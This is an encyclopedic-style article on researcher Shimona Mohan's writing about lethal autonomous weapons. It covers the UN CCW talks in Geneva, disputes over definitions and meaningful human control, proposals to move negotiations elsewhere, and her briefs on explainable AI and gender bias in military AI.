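# Shimona Mohan on lethal autonomous weapons and the UN talks in Geneva

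## Shimona Mohan, autonomous weapons and the Geneva talks

Shimona Mohan is an Indian researcher on security, technology and gender at the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) in Geneva. She works partly on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), roughly, weapons that select and attack targets by themselves once activated. States have discussed these weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, but they have not agreed on binding rules. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *You cannot hold a machine accountable* that in November 2026 Russia blocked formal negotiations and the 128 member states settled for more talks until 2028.

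Mohan earned a master's degree in international affairs at the Geneva Graduate Institute. She wrote *Lethal autonomous weapons systems and existing legal frameworks* (2020), a 47-page study of national regulations that also drew on interviews with experts, with Bram Goede, Abby Naumann and Shubhangi Priya. She first worked at UNIDIR as a Graduate Professional, according to Youth4Disarmament's profile *Shimona Mohan*. By August 2022 she was a Junior Fellow at the Observer Research Foundation (ORF), a think tank in New Delhi. By March 2024 she was back at UNIDIR, whose staff page *Shimona Mohan* now lists her as a Researcher in its Integrated Approaches Programme.

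Seven of Mohan's later pieces and appearances bear on autonomous weapons:

- August 2022: *Managing Expectations* (2022), an ORF brief on explainable AI, meaning methods that let people understand why an AI system produced a given output.
- January 2023: an essay for the Observer Research Foundation on why the Geneva talks were deadlocked.
- August 2023: *Filling the Blanks* (2023), an ORF brief on gender bias in military AI.
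- March 2024: *Fixing Gender Glitches in Military AI* (2024), a presentation at a side event of the Geneva talks.
- August 2024: a factsheet on gender and LAWS for UNIDIR (2024), written with Dongyoun Cho.
- July 2025: Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues' *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain and its Implications* (2025), a UNIDIR report with Mohan among its six authors.
- August 2025: Bhatt and Mohan's *Military AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2025), a podcast interview for Carnegie India.

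Only the January 2023 essay is mainly about the negotiations. Elsewhere, Mohan discusses them when writing about opaque software, biased data or military AI in general.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

In the factsheet, Mohan and Cho give the usual working description of LAWS as systems built to select and engage (attack) targets with no human intervention after activation. They also note that no agreed definition exists.

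An ordinary armed drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a pilot watches the video feed and decides when to fire. In *Lethal autonomous weapon systems*, Creutz (2026) sorts weapons by the human's role. With a human in the loop, someone must approve each use of lethal force. A human on the loop monitors the weapon and can intervene. With humans out of the loop, nobody can intervene after activation. A weapon doesn't strictly need AI to act alone, since it can follow a fixed sequence of programmed steps.

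The most common example is the Kargu-2, a drone from the Turkish company STM. In March 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that forces allied to Libya's Turkish-backed government had used an autonomous armed drone against retreating troops. The Lieber Institute's *Holding Autonomy to Account* (2021) took the episode as a sign that such weapons already existed. Creutz is more careful, writing that it remains unclear whether fully autonomous weapons have killed anyone, and that neither states nor manufacturers seem willing to say whether cases like the Libyan one count. Observers on the ground can see the drone and the strike but can't tell whether a person or the software chose the target.

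Better evidence from Libya would not settle the matter, because governments disagree about what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. *Understanding the Global Debate on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bhatt and Bharadwaj, 2024) collects their competing definitions. Argentina, the Philippines and nine other delegations include any weapon that can identify and engage targets in response to triggers in its surroundings, without human intervention. France also required that the weapon be able to modify its own programming and set its own objectives. In 2018, China reserved the term for completely autonomous weapons that nobody can stop after launch. Russia in 2022 treated lethal autonomous weapons as something that did not yet exist on any battlefield.

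If the UN panel was right about what happened, the Kargu-2 drone is an autonomous weapon under the Argentine wording. Under the Chinese wording it is not, if an operator could still have called it back. Under the Russian wording, no weapon now in service qualifies. A state can therefore favour a ban on "LAWS" without giving up any weapon it owns or plans to buy, which is a good reason the definition has stayed open. In the briefing *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chairs the talks, named three points of controversy: whether to include existing defensive systems, what part a human operator must play, and whether the word "lethal" should matter.

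Even on a broad definition, LAWS are only a small part of how armies use AI. Persi Paoli and colleagues, including Mohan, call the subject "an important yet narrow field of application" and list it alongside intelligence analysis, logistics, training and command. The boundary between LAWS and other military AI is not sharp. Creutz's account of possible autonomous weapons includes Israel's Lavender, an AI-assisted system for identifying and tracking suspected Hamas members, although somebody else has to carry out the attack if software only proposes a target.

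### Meaningful human control

One way around the problem of defining autonomous weapons is to focus more on what people must do than on what the machine is. Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons law, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" for this approach, according to the Future of Life Institute. The idea is that people must understand a weapon well enough, and keep enough influence over it, to be responsible for each use of force.

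Hardly anyone objects to that as a sentiment. In den Bosch told diplomats in 2025 that everybody seemed to agree on the need for some human involvement, if only because no military wants a weapon it cannot predict. The trouble is in the word "enough". Must a person control the weapon directly, or will indirect control do? Does an operator who takes the device out of its box count as human intervention? (Probably not, in den Bosch thought, but where does one draw the line?)

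Suppose an operator sends a drone to search a ten-kilometre square for radar vehicles, gives it one hour, and loses the radio link after a minute. The drone finds a vehicle and destroys it. The operator controlled that attack if control means setting the area, the type of target and the time limit in advance, but not if it means that somebody must look at the target before the weapon fires.

The answer considerably affects the military value of these weapons. Creutz says one attraction of autonomy is that they can keep working when jamming cuts communications. Requiring live approval would remove that advantage. A rule that good programming could satisfy would preserve it, but would also permit much of what campaigners want to stop.

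The texts states have agreed on mostly avoid the phrase. In 2019 states called human judgement "essential" and added that people can exercise responsibility for a weapon in various ways across its life cycle, from design to use. That wording is loose enough to fit both readings of the radar case. In den Bosch's later proposal, "context-appropriate human judgement and control", keeps the word "control" but makes how much of it the law requires depend on the circumstances.

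### The convention and its consensus rule

States adopted the CCW on 10 October 1980, and it entered into force in 1983, according to *The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The treaty consists of a framework convention, which sets out how states join and how they may add protocols, and five protocols so far, each of which prohibits or restricts a particular kind of weapon. *1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons and its Protocols*, a guide by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) for states considering joining, lists among them Protocol IV of 1995, on blinding laser weapons, and Protocol V of 2003, on explosives left behind after a war.

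The laser protocol is a precedent because states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently before armies had begun to use them. The original hope was for a similar sixth protocol on LAWS.

The states that have joined the treaty, the High Contracting Parties, meet every year and hold a larger Review Conference about every five years. They created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups can attend and speak at its sessions, but only the High Contracting Parties take decisions. The GGE cannot make law, but it can recommend a text, which the parties may take up, ignore or send back for more work.

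Decisions at each of these stages require consensus, meaning that no party objects. *Majorities, Not Consensus*, from the Hamburg peace research institute IFSH, describes this rule as more a tradition than an explicit requirement. In 1980 the delegates adopted the convention without a vote because they could not agree on how to vote. The convention then required later protocols to be adopted in the same way, and the rules of procedure refer to that clause.

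In practice, each party can veto both procedure and substance. Varella (2024), in *CCW Meeting Made Informal Due to Russia's Objections to Civil Society*, describes how Russia refused in November 2024 to confirm the rules of procedure for the annual meeting unless the other parties restricted observers. The meeting went ahead informally.

The consensus rule has serious defenders. The CCW's members include all the major military powers, unlike those of some other weapons treaties, and in den Bosch argues that a slow agreement that everybody supports is better than a quick one with little support among these powers. India and the United States have warned that parallel processes could produce competing sets of rules. In the 2023 essay, Mohan calls consensus the GGE's most visible flaw.

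### Ban, regulate, or rely on existing law

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, already requires attackers to distinguish soldiers from civilians, keep civilian harm in proportion to the military gain and take precautions. Human Rights Watch (2021) observed that states agree this law applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is adequate. This disagreement has led to three broad positions, though governments do not fit them as neatly as summaries suggest.

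The oldest demand is for a treaty banning all LAWS. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of civil society groups launched in 2012, has pressed from the start for binding rules before the weapons become common. Its members fear that the machines will escape control or kill the wrong people, and that nobody will be held responsible for attacks. Among governments, Creutz lists African, Latin American and Caribbean states and the Non-Aligned Movement as supporters of a full ban. This grouping is rough. India, for example, belongs to the Movement but thinks it is too early to negotiate a treaty. Argentina, Costa Rica, the Philippines and eleven other delegations proposed a draft protocol in 2023 that would regulate LAWS, according to Bhatt and Bharadwaj.

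A second group wants to prohibit weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law and regulate the others. France, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden proposed this "two-tier approach" to the GGE in 2022, and Creutz counts Austria and Italy among its supporters. In 2023 UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked for a treaty of this kind by 2026. China accepts the approach in principle but wants agreement on a working description of LAWS before any treaty. Its own description is very narrow, as the Kargu-2 shows.

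The prohibition in the two-tier approach adds little, because the GGE had already concluded in 2019 that a state must not use an autonomous weapon that is incapable of complying with humanitarian law. The main dispute is over the regulations for other autonomous weapons, such as limits on the kinds of target or the length of an operation, and over whether those regulations would be binding.

In Creutz's table, the United States, Israel and Russia see no need for new binding rules. They would rely on existing law or at most a political declaration, a public commitment without legal force. States developing these weapons argue that they can spare soldiers' lives and react faster than people, and some governments hold that machines might follow the law better than humans. The United States launched a voluntary declaration on military AI in 2023, while Russia, on Creutz's reading, opposes even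 voluntary rules. Bhatt and Bharadwaj list the United States with Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom as supporting prohibitions and regulations based on existing law. India and Türkiye are closer to the American position. India favours a political document built on principles that the GGE has already agreed, and Türkiye favours a political guideline with exchanges of good practice.

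### From 2013 to the 2023 mandate

The subject reached the UN through its human rights bodies. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial killings, presented a report on "lethal autonomous robots" to the Human Rights Council and called on states to stop developing, testing and deploying them until an international discussion could begin. States preferred to hold that discussion among disarmament diplomats, and later that year the CCW's parties agreed to convene an informal meeting of experts. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists three such meetings, in 2014, 2015 and 2016.

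The Fifth Review Conference, in 2016, replaced them with the GGE, which first met in November 2017 with India as chair. The group drew up ten possible principles in 2018 and added an eleventh, on the interaction between humans and machines, in 2019. The parties endorsed these Guiding Principles that year. They affirm that humanitarian law applies to LAWS, that humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, and that developers should assess and reduce risks. They set no limit on any particular weapon, and Mohan describes them as resting on "the least common denominators". By then the options were much the same as they are now: a treaty, a political declaration, further discussion of how existing law applies, or nothing new.

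The GGE was meant to spend the next two years turning principles into recommendations. Its mandate required it to report to the Sixth Review Conference in December 2021 on a "normative and operational framework", meaning a set of rules and a way to apply them. The group met three times in 2021 but could not agree even on how to write up its deliberations, so the chair attached a personal summary to the report. The Review Conference told the group to continue its work. In 2022 the GGE adopted a short report that mainly restated that states are responsible for their wrongful acts and must obey humanitarian law.

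The talks made some progress in May 2023, when the GGE concluded that states should limit the types of target these weapons can engage and the duration and scope of their operations, and should train the people who operate them. Impatience was also growing outside the CCW. In December the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, passed its first resolution on LAWS with 152 votes in favour; India and Russia voted against.

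That year the CCW's parties also gave the GGE the new task of formulating, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a declaration, so governments that wanted a protocol and those that wanted voluntary guidelines could both accept the wording. The group could now draft provisions, in what became the chair's "rolling text", without settling whether they would be legally binding. The parties asked the group to finish the work before the end of 2025 if possible, and to report to the Seventh Review Conference at the end of 2026.

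## The 2023 essay on why the talks were deadlocked

Mohan published *Catch (20)22* with the Observer Research Foundation on 3 January 2023, after a year in which the GGE agreed on almost nothing. In this short essay, Mohan sets out a paradox, blames it on two faults in how the GGE works, and proposes taking the talks elsewhere.

The paradox is that the talks are both necessary for regulation and an obstacle to it. When Mohan wrote, the GGE was the only multilateral forum devoted to LAWS, so ending it would have left none. But Mohan thinks the yearly meetings have also "arguably hampered" rulemaking. Meanwhile, armies keep developing the weapons and, according to Mohan, deploying them, so governments are losing the chance to regulate them in advance.

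Mohan doesn't explain how the talks could delay rules rather than just fail to produce them, but there is some evidence for a mechanism. Human Rights Watch's *An Agenda for Action* (2022), published two months before Mohan's essay, made a much longer case for leaving the CCW. It reported that some governments which wanted a treaty were privately reluctant to start work on one elsewhere, because they had long called for progress in the CCW and feared appearing to act in bad faith. If so, the Geneva talks were holding back the alternatives, at least a little.

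### Vetoes and diplomats

Mohan objects to the consensus rule mostly because the parties want opposite things. Mohan names Russia, South Korea, Israel and Türkiye as countries that research, develop, test, deploy or trade in LAWS and may benefit from having no rules. Countries that can't build such weapons, or that fear an adversary's, may want strong rules soon. Both groups have a veto, but it is far more useful to the states that want no rules, since a deadlock means there are none. Mohan calls the result a "tyranny of equals".

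The four countries probably benefit from deadlock, but they did not necessarily cause it. Most parties asked the 2021 Review Conference for a binding protocol, and Human Rights Watch named Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opponents. In July 2022 India joined Russia and the United States in arguing that autonomous weapons could reduce civilian casualties. Mohan, writing for an Indian think tank, does not discuss India's part in the talks and mentions the United States only as a defender of the forum.

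Russia's conduct in 2022 is the best evidence for this half of the diagnosis. In March it refused to adopt the agenda, saying that sanctions kept its representatives from travelling to Geneva, and the GGE lost two of its five days before continuing informally. According to Stop Killer Robots, in *Russia leads an assault on progress at UN discussions* (2022), the Brazilian chair of the July session circulated a draft with conclusions on both prohibitions and regulations. Nearly all delegations worked on it for four days, while Russia objected to including either. At 17:15 on the last day the chair produced a new draft without those sections. Russia then refused to let anyone amend it, even to correct the grammar, and the exhausted delegates accepted it at 22:00. The campaign is not a neutral source, but the thin report that the GGE adopted that day is consistent with its account.

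Mohan also blames the deadlock on who takes part in the talks. The GGE's "governmental experts" are mostly diplomats, who may have only a general idea of LAWS. Policy staff cannot easily answer the technical, legal and military questions the subject raises, and the GGE has no structured way of getting answers from anyone else. The same officials therefore repeat the same discussions each year in what Mohan calls an "intergovernmental echo chamber". In Mohan's account, the debates about definitions, autonomy and meaningful human control had "plateaued" because nobody brought in the knowledge that might have advanced them, and the positions hardened.

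This second charge is weaker. The GGE let outsiders speak, although Russia and India tried in July 2022 to stop campaign groups from commenting on the draft report. Mohan could fairly answer that letting experts speak from the floor is different from asking them to settle a technical point. But the July draft failed because one government rejected its content, and a technical briefing would not have changed that. A briefing would not have settled many of the disputes over definitions either, since Chinese diplomats, for example, presumably understand how narrow their description of LAWS is.

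Better guidance might have helped in some cases. Mei Ching Liu of RSIS, a Singapore research school that observed the 2025 sessions, reported that delegations disagreed about including the "identification" of targets in the definition partly because they meant different things by the word. Some took it to cover everything from finding a target to matching it with the intended one, while others took it to mean only classifying the target, a difference that a technical panel could settle quickly.

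Mohan's harshest judgement is on the 11 Guiding Principles of 2019, the GGE's main achievement up to then. Mohan writes that when the GGE does reach consensus, it is usually a "pyrrhic victory". Because any state can veto a text, it can contain only what is acceptable both to the states building these weapons and to the states afraid of them. The principles were still useful in one way. They call the CCW "an appropriate framework" for the subject, which Human Rights Watch read as an admission that there could be others. Delegates understood that the wording mattered, and in July 2022 they argued at length over whether the CCW was "an" or "the" appropriate forum.

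The plateau ended in September 2026, when nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, as Geo News reported in *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). They reached agreement in the forum Mohan had dismissed, with the consensus rule still in place. One change was the deadline set by the 2023 mandate. Human Rights Watch had listed the lack of deadlines among the CCW's faults in 2022, though Mohan does not mention them. The deadline probably helped, although agreeing on what a weapon is commits a government to much less than agreeing not to use it.

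### Taking the talks elsewhere

To escape the paradox, Mohan suggests moving the talks to a forum where the obstacles are absent or smaller. This could be a civil society initiative, a conference under the UN General Assembly, or an ad hoc process led by one state. These options overlap, because campaigners can't adopt a treaty and need a government to host the negotiations.

Mohan cites the treaties banning landmines and cluster munitions, both of which followed failed talks in the CCW. In 1995–96 the convention's First Review Conference produced a complicated protocol on landmines that fell well short of a ban. Canada invited governments that wanted a ban to Ottawa in October 1996, and its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, ended the meeting by challenging them to return and sign one by the end of the next year. Ten years later the Third Review Conference declined to negotiate on cluster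 munitions, which scatter bomblets over a wide area, and Norway announced on the last day that it would start its own process. Mohan's model for a General Assembly conference is the 2017 nuclear ban treaty, which grew out of frustration with the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty rather than the CCW.

| Treaty | Who led | Time to adoption | Major powers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Treaty (1997) | Canada, with a core group of ten other states | 11 months from the Ottawa meeting | China, Russia, United States |
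| Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) | Norway, with a core group of six | 15 months from the first Oslo conference | China, Russia, United States |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa, through the General Assembly | 7 months from the mandate, after several years of preparation | All nuclear-armed states |

The landmine and cluster munition talks dealt with the veto by limiting who could participate fully. To negotiate the final text of the landmine treaty, a government first had to sign a declaration committing it to conclude a ban by the end of 1997. Other governments could only observe. Substantive changes needed a two-thirds majority, though neither process held a vote. The United States asked for a geographic exception and other loopholes in the landmine treaty. Campaigners lobbied against these, and the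 other governments rejected them. The United States stayed out of the treaty, but in the CCW it could have blocked it.

The General Assembly is the slower route, but Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2021 that nearly every state belongs to it, which makes its decisions harder to dismiss. But campaigners had to stay outside the working groups that negotiated the nuclear text, whereas they had almost the same standing as governments in the landmine and cluster munition talks. That difference matters for Mohan's complaint about expertise, because leaving the CCW removes the veto but the same foreign ministries will send the same diplomats. The new talks will gain knowledge only if the hosts invite people who have it.

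The Assembly's advantage is that it can vote. It approved the nuclear negotiations by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, and the conference adopted the treaty by 122 to 1. The Netherlands cast the only vote against, which would have blocked the treaty under a consensus rule.

LAWS are a harder case than mines or cluster munitions, partly because they have no comparable group of known victims. Mines and cluster munitions had already injured many people when talks on them began, and survivors lobbied the negotiators in person. Israel had also used cluster munitions heavily in Lebanon only months before the 2006 Review Conference.

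The other difficulty is that the governments in Ottawa and Oslo knew they wanted to ban a type of object that everybody could recognise. In the essay, Mohan argues only about the forum and never says whether LAWS should be banned or regulated. That is reasonable for a short piece, but it leaves her remedy incomplete. A process that admits only governments with a common aim has to begin by stating that aim, and supporters of a LAWS treaty disagree about whether to ban all the weapons or only some. Human Rights Watch thought that most supporters had accepted the two-tier approach by 2022. If so, the opening declaration might not be too hard to write.

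### The case for staying in the CCW

Mohan reports the main counter-argument fairly. The United States argues that the GGE is uniquely suited to the subject because it combines diplomatic, military, legal, policy and technical expertise. Mohan's own view of the group is nearly the opposite. Many governments also want to balance military necessity against humanitarian concerns, and prefer to do so in a forum that deals with security.

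The stronger point is that the CCW's members include the countries most likely to build and use autonomous weapons. A treaty among countries that were never going to have such weapons would change little on the battlefield. This objection applies only partly to the cluster munition talks, because more than half of the countries with stockpiles took part, along with two-thirds of the producers and users. The nuclear treaty may be a closer parallel for LAWS. The countries with nuclear weapons ignored its negotiations, and none has joined since.

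Human Rights Watch replies that a treaty can change the behaviour of countries outside it by making a weapon disreputable. It reports that many of the 47 countries that had cluster munitions but had not joined the convention banning them were phasing them out. By its count in 2021, the United States had carried out only one cluster munition strike since the convention's adoption. Countries that did join had destroyed 99 per cent of their declared cluster munitions by 2022, and the landmine treaty had led to the destruction of more than 55 million mines.

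These results are substantial, but the evidence is weaker for countries outside the treaties than for members. A country may retire a weapon because it is old or unreliable, or carry out few strikes because it fights few wars of the relevant kind. Later events also weaken the argument. The United States sent cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. In 2025 Lithuania left the cluster munitions convention, and Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. All five border Russia, which had joined neither. A stigma seems to restrain governments that feel fairly safe, but less so once a neighbour that never accepted it becomes threatening. Supporters of a LAWS treaty without Russia would have to expect the same pressure.

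A treaty made outside the CCW need not lack legitimacy. Governments negotiated the landmine and cluster munition treaties outside the UN, yet the UN secretary-general is the depositary for both and convenes their meetings. In 2022 the Mine Ban Treaty had 164 parties, compared with 126 for the CCW. The CCW talks could also continue alongside a second set, but diplomats' time is limited, and small delegations in particular could struggle to follow both.

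### The General Assembly since 2023

Governments have tried part of what Mohan proposed. On 1 November 2023 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, approved its first resolution on LAWS, according to the United Nations' press release *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023). The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for the following year. Liu points out in *A Shared Interest, Divergent Agendas* (2026) that the discussion could therefore have continued in New York if the CCW's parties had failed to agree later that month to renew the GGE's mandate.

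The resolution also led the secretary-general to collect governments' views. His August 2024 report drew on 58 submissions from more than 73 countries, plus 33 from the ICRC and civil society groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024). Austria, the resolution's main sponsor, held an international conference in Vienna in April 2024. In December 2024 the Assembly passed a second resolution with 166 votes in favour, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. The new resolution ordered two days of informal consultations in New York, open to all UN members, observer states and outside organisations.

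Those consultations took place on 12 and 13 May 2025. They were meant to cover subjects that had received less attention in Geneva, such as human rights, ethics and security, as Stop Killer Robots explained in *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom asked in its statement for a treaty banning the weapons and a moratorium until one existed. It also wanted states to consider gender in every decision on the subject (WILPF 2025). Mohan had wanted this kind of broader discussion, but it lasted two days and involved no negotiation. Australia, speaking for 21 states, warned that moving the talks would waste expertise built up in the GGE.

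The General Assembly adopted its next resolution on 1 December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025). It called on the CCW in Geneva to complete the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations", according to the summary in Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Some observers were disappointed, but Liu considers the resolution realistic because it kept up pressure on the GGE while showing opponents that other routes existed.

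A lack of votes in the Assembly has probably not held this route back. The nuclear negotiations went ahead with 113 votes in favour, far fewer than any of these resolutions received. But none of the three resolutions opened treaty negotiations, and many governments that vote for more discussion might not vote to open negotiations. Even committed supporters were still working through the CCW. In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 countries that they were ready to negotiate "within the CCW", on the basis of the chair's draft. A year later more than 70 states supported using that work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026).

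Liu's article, published shortly before the GGE's last session in August and September 2026, offers an explanation of why they have stayed that makes Mohan's paradox more precise. Liu argues that opponents of a treaty want the talks to continue in the CCW indefinitely without leading anywhere, so they need the GGE to succeed modestly. If it failed outright, supporters could say the forum had failed and go to the General Assembly or start their own process, where nobody would have a veto. If it agreed on a text, supporters would find it hard to persuade others to abandon a decade of work. Opponents could even accept formal negotiations and block the treaty at the end. Liu notes that Russia, which was very obstructive in 2022, said in March 2026 that it was prepared to show "restraint" so that the GGE could reach consensus.

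Liu warns that if supporters leave the CCW talks too soon, they may lose governments that want an instrument only under the CCW, as well as countries such as France and Singapore that have not said whether they think a binding instrument is necessary.

The extension of the talks to 2028 fits Liu's prediction that opponents could accept a renewed mandate that stopped short of treaty negotiations. It doesn't prove that they planned the outcome, since governments that conceded as little as possible at each meeting would have reached the same result.

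## The briefs on opaque and gender-biased AI in weapons

Mohan makes the technical case for oversight in the two ORF briefs, on explainable AI (2022) and on gender (2023), and in the 2024 UNIDIR factsheet. Mohan argues in them that people often can't see how an AI system reaches its results, that the results can be biased against particular groups, and that the armies building the weapons are the only ones checking them. The 2023 essay hardly discusses the technology.

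### Black boxes

A machine-learning system derives its rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. The rules usually end up as a mass of numbers, and nobody can tell from them why the system gave a particular answer. Mohan uses the common term "black box" for this. The main danger is that a system can be right for the wrong reason. Mohan's example is software that seemed to recognise horses but was relying on watermarks and copyright tags on the horse photographs. A weapon with a similar fault could pass all its trials and fail for the first time in combat.

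One remedy, called an "ante-hoc" method, is to use a model simple enough to follow from start to finish. A ship's defensive gun that fires at anything approaching fast enough is a rough example. "Post-hoc" methods leave the complex model as it is and add a second model to explain its outputs. Some work only on models with a particular structure, while others work on any black box, for example by covering parts of a photograph to see whether the answer changes. Either way, the explanation is a reconstruction and may be incomplete. Software might classify a picture as a horse because of the tail, the hooves, the background or some mixture, and Mohan notes that current methods cannot determine which of these matters to the user.

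Mohan also reports a trade-off between performance and explainability. Simple models are easy to explain but can't do much, while the more capable ones are too complex to follow. But Mohan adds that higher-performing systems are not necessarily more accurate or less biased, so it is hard to say what an army would lose by choosing the simpler model.

For many weapons, the trade-off does not arise. Wood (2024) points out in *Explainable AI in the military domain* that most autonomous weapons then in use had little or no AI. An anti-radiation missile, for instance, homes in on radar signals. The trade-off matters for newer weapons that have to interpret images or tell people apart.

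Mohan also reports that the effort of interpreting explanations could make users perform worse, according to evaluations of an explainable AI programme that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched in 2016. This is a problem for human control, because an explanation is supposed to give the operator grounds for refusing a strike. An operator who sees only a box around a vehicle and the word "hostile" has no such grounds, but one who has only ten seconds to read six charts will probably approve the strike anyway.

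Mohan proposes deciding in advance who needs to know what, presenting the information to suit them, and training operators to use it. This is sensible, but Mohan does not define human control in the brief or say how much an operator must understand to have it. Nobody could therefore use the brief to decide whether a particular weapon allows human control.

Wood thinks operators need to predict what the weapon will do much more than they need explanations. Soldiers already work with animals this way. A dog handler, for example, knows how the dog will behave without knowing why. In Wood's view, explanations mostly help the engineers who design a system or investigate its failures, and may make soldiers overconfident.

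This argument is persuasive for soldiers in the field, but their predictions rest on situations they have already seen. The horse classifier would have seemed predictable until somebody showed it a horse without a watermark. Engineers have to look for such faults before an army issues the weapon, and explanations can help them. Mohan's 2023 brief is closer to this position, since it recommends explainability tools from Google, Microsoft and IBM to developers looking for gender bias.

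According to Mohan, the Indian Navy became interested in explainable AI in 2020 because it thought commanders would be reluctant to adopt AI whose recommendations they did not trust. So explainable AI could easily increase the use of AI in war rather than restrain it.

### How bias gets in

Mohan traces bias to data, algorithms and people. A system trained on few pictures of women will probably be worse at recognising them, and good data are scarce. UN Women estimated that only 13 per cent of countries have a dedicated budget for gender statistics. An algorithm can also repeat or strengthen a pattern in the data. If the people labelling photographs keep marking nurses as women and doctors as men, the software will apply the same rule to new photographs. People also decide what to test and which odd results to ignore.

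The evidence does not support one of Mohan's civilian examples. The 2023 brief calls Apple's credit card algorithm "sexist" and cites a 2019 news report about complaints that it gave men higher credit limits. New York's financial regulator investigated those complaints and reported in March 2021 that it had found no unlawful discrimination.

Mohan gives two examples of what bias could do in a weapon. In one, the system takes a civilian man for a combatant because it associates men with fighting. Suppose that 1,000 men live in a town and 50 of them are fighters. The software correctly flags 90 per cent of the fighters but also flags 10 per cent of the civilians. That makes 45 fighters and 95 civilians, so about two in three of the men it flags are civilians. (The numbers are invented, but the problem is general: when fighters are rare, even a modest error rate produces more false targets than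 real ones.)

More representative data might not fix this, because the bias may come from military practice. DCAF, a Geneva centre on security governance, reports in *Operationalising IHL in AI-Enabled and Autonomous Military Systems* (2026) that participants in an expert meeting in Geneva in March 2026 gave the example of forces that had treated men of military age as likely combatants. Software trained on a complete and accurate record of those forces' strikes would learn to do the same. But the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Wood assumes that states acting in good faith will therefore set their weapons to miss some real targets rather than hit false ones. With a stricter setting, the weapon in the invented town would mistake fewer than 95 civilians for targets but miss more of the 50 fighters.

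In Mohan's other example, a weapon instructed to attack only objects fails to recognise a woman as human, classifies her as an object and fires. The example omits a step, because the weapon must also mistake her for the kind of object it is looking for, such as a tank. A more likely danger is that the weapon finds a real military target, fails to detect the woman standing next to it, and attacks. In an article that the Khaleej Times republished, Katherine Chandler, a Georgetown University professor who was studying the subject for UNIDIR, gave a version closer to this, with the woman near a military fortification.

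### What the figures measure

Mohan's most quoted statistic comes from a 2021 article by Genevieve Smith and Ishita Rustagi of the University of California, Berkeley. Mohan calls it a Stanford study because it appeared in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review*. Smith and Rustagi collected publicly reported cases of bias in AI systems dating back to 1988. Of the 133 systems they listed, 59 (44 per cent) showed gender bias and 34 (26 per cent) showed both gender and racial bias.

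These percentages describe systems already known to be biased, so they don't measure how common gender bias is in AI generally. Mohan's 2023 brief correctly refers to "133 biased AI systems". In the factsheet for UNIDIR, however, Mohan and Cho write that a review of "133 AI systems employed across sectors" found gender bias in 44 per cent, which a reader would naturally take as a general rate.

The 2018 study *Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, is better evidence because it measured error rates directly. They tested three companies' commercial software on photographs of faces, which it had to label male or female. The software was accurate for lighter-skinned men but wrong for up to about 34 per cent of darker-skinned women. Mohan writes that such software does "not recognise" these women, and Mohan and Cho write that it does "not detect certain faces". But the error *Gender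 Shades* measured was labelling a woman as a man, not failing to detect a person.

The study therefore gives little support to the example of the woman mistaken for an object. It supports the other example better than Mohan suggests, because a weapon that mistook a woman for a man might then classify her as a fighter, on the assumption that men are fighters.

All of this evidence is civilian, and Mohan and Cho acknowledge that there is less research on military systems. The 36 military lawyers, officials, technologists and other experts at the DCAF meeting described similar dangers, though from informed judgement rather than measurement. Software might treat young men carrying guns for hunting or a ceremony as lawful targets, or fail to recognise a minority dialect and so miss the civilians speaking it. According to the report on the meeting, nobody had yet shown that the mitigation needed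 to comply with humanitarian law was possible, which is a more pessimistic view of remedies than Mohan's.

### Bias in the Geneva texts

Most of what follows on the GGE up to 2024 comes from Mohan. In 2017 and 2018 delegates talked about including gender perspectives and balancing the membership of delegations. From 2019 they also discussed bias in data sets and algorithms, and the GGE's 2021 report mentioned data sets that could amplify gender or race bias. Delegates kept raising the subject in 2022 and 2023, but the final documents of those years left it out.

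Part of the dispute was about a 2021 draft that referred to "social biases, including gender and racial bias". According to Mohan, many countries wanted to delete "gender biases" and keep only "social biases", which was more politically neutral. Chandler reported that opponents of the 2021 wording, whom the article does not name, objected partly because they wanted more research on whether AI systems are biased at all. This objection is weak for civilian systems, since *Gender Shades* had appeared three years earlier, but it is stronger for weapons. However, armies hold the systems and data that such research would need, so a government that asks for more evidence could help supply it.

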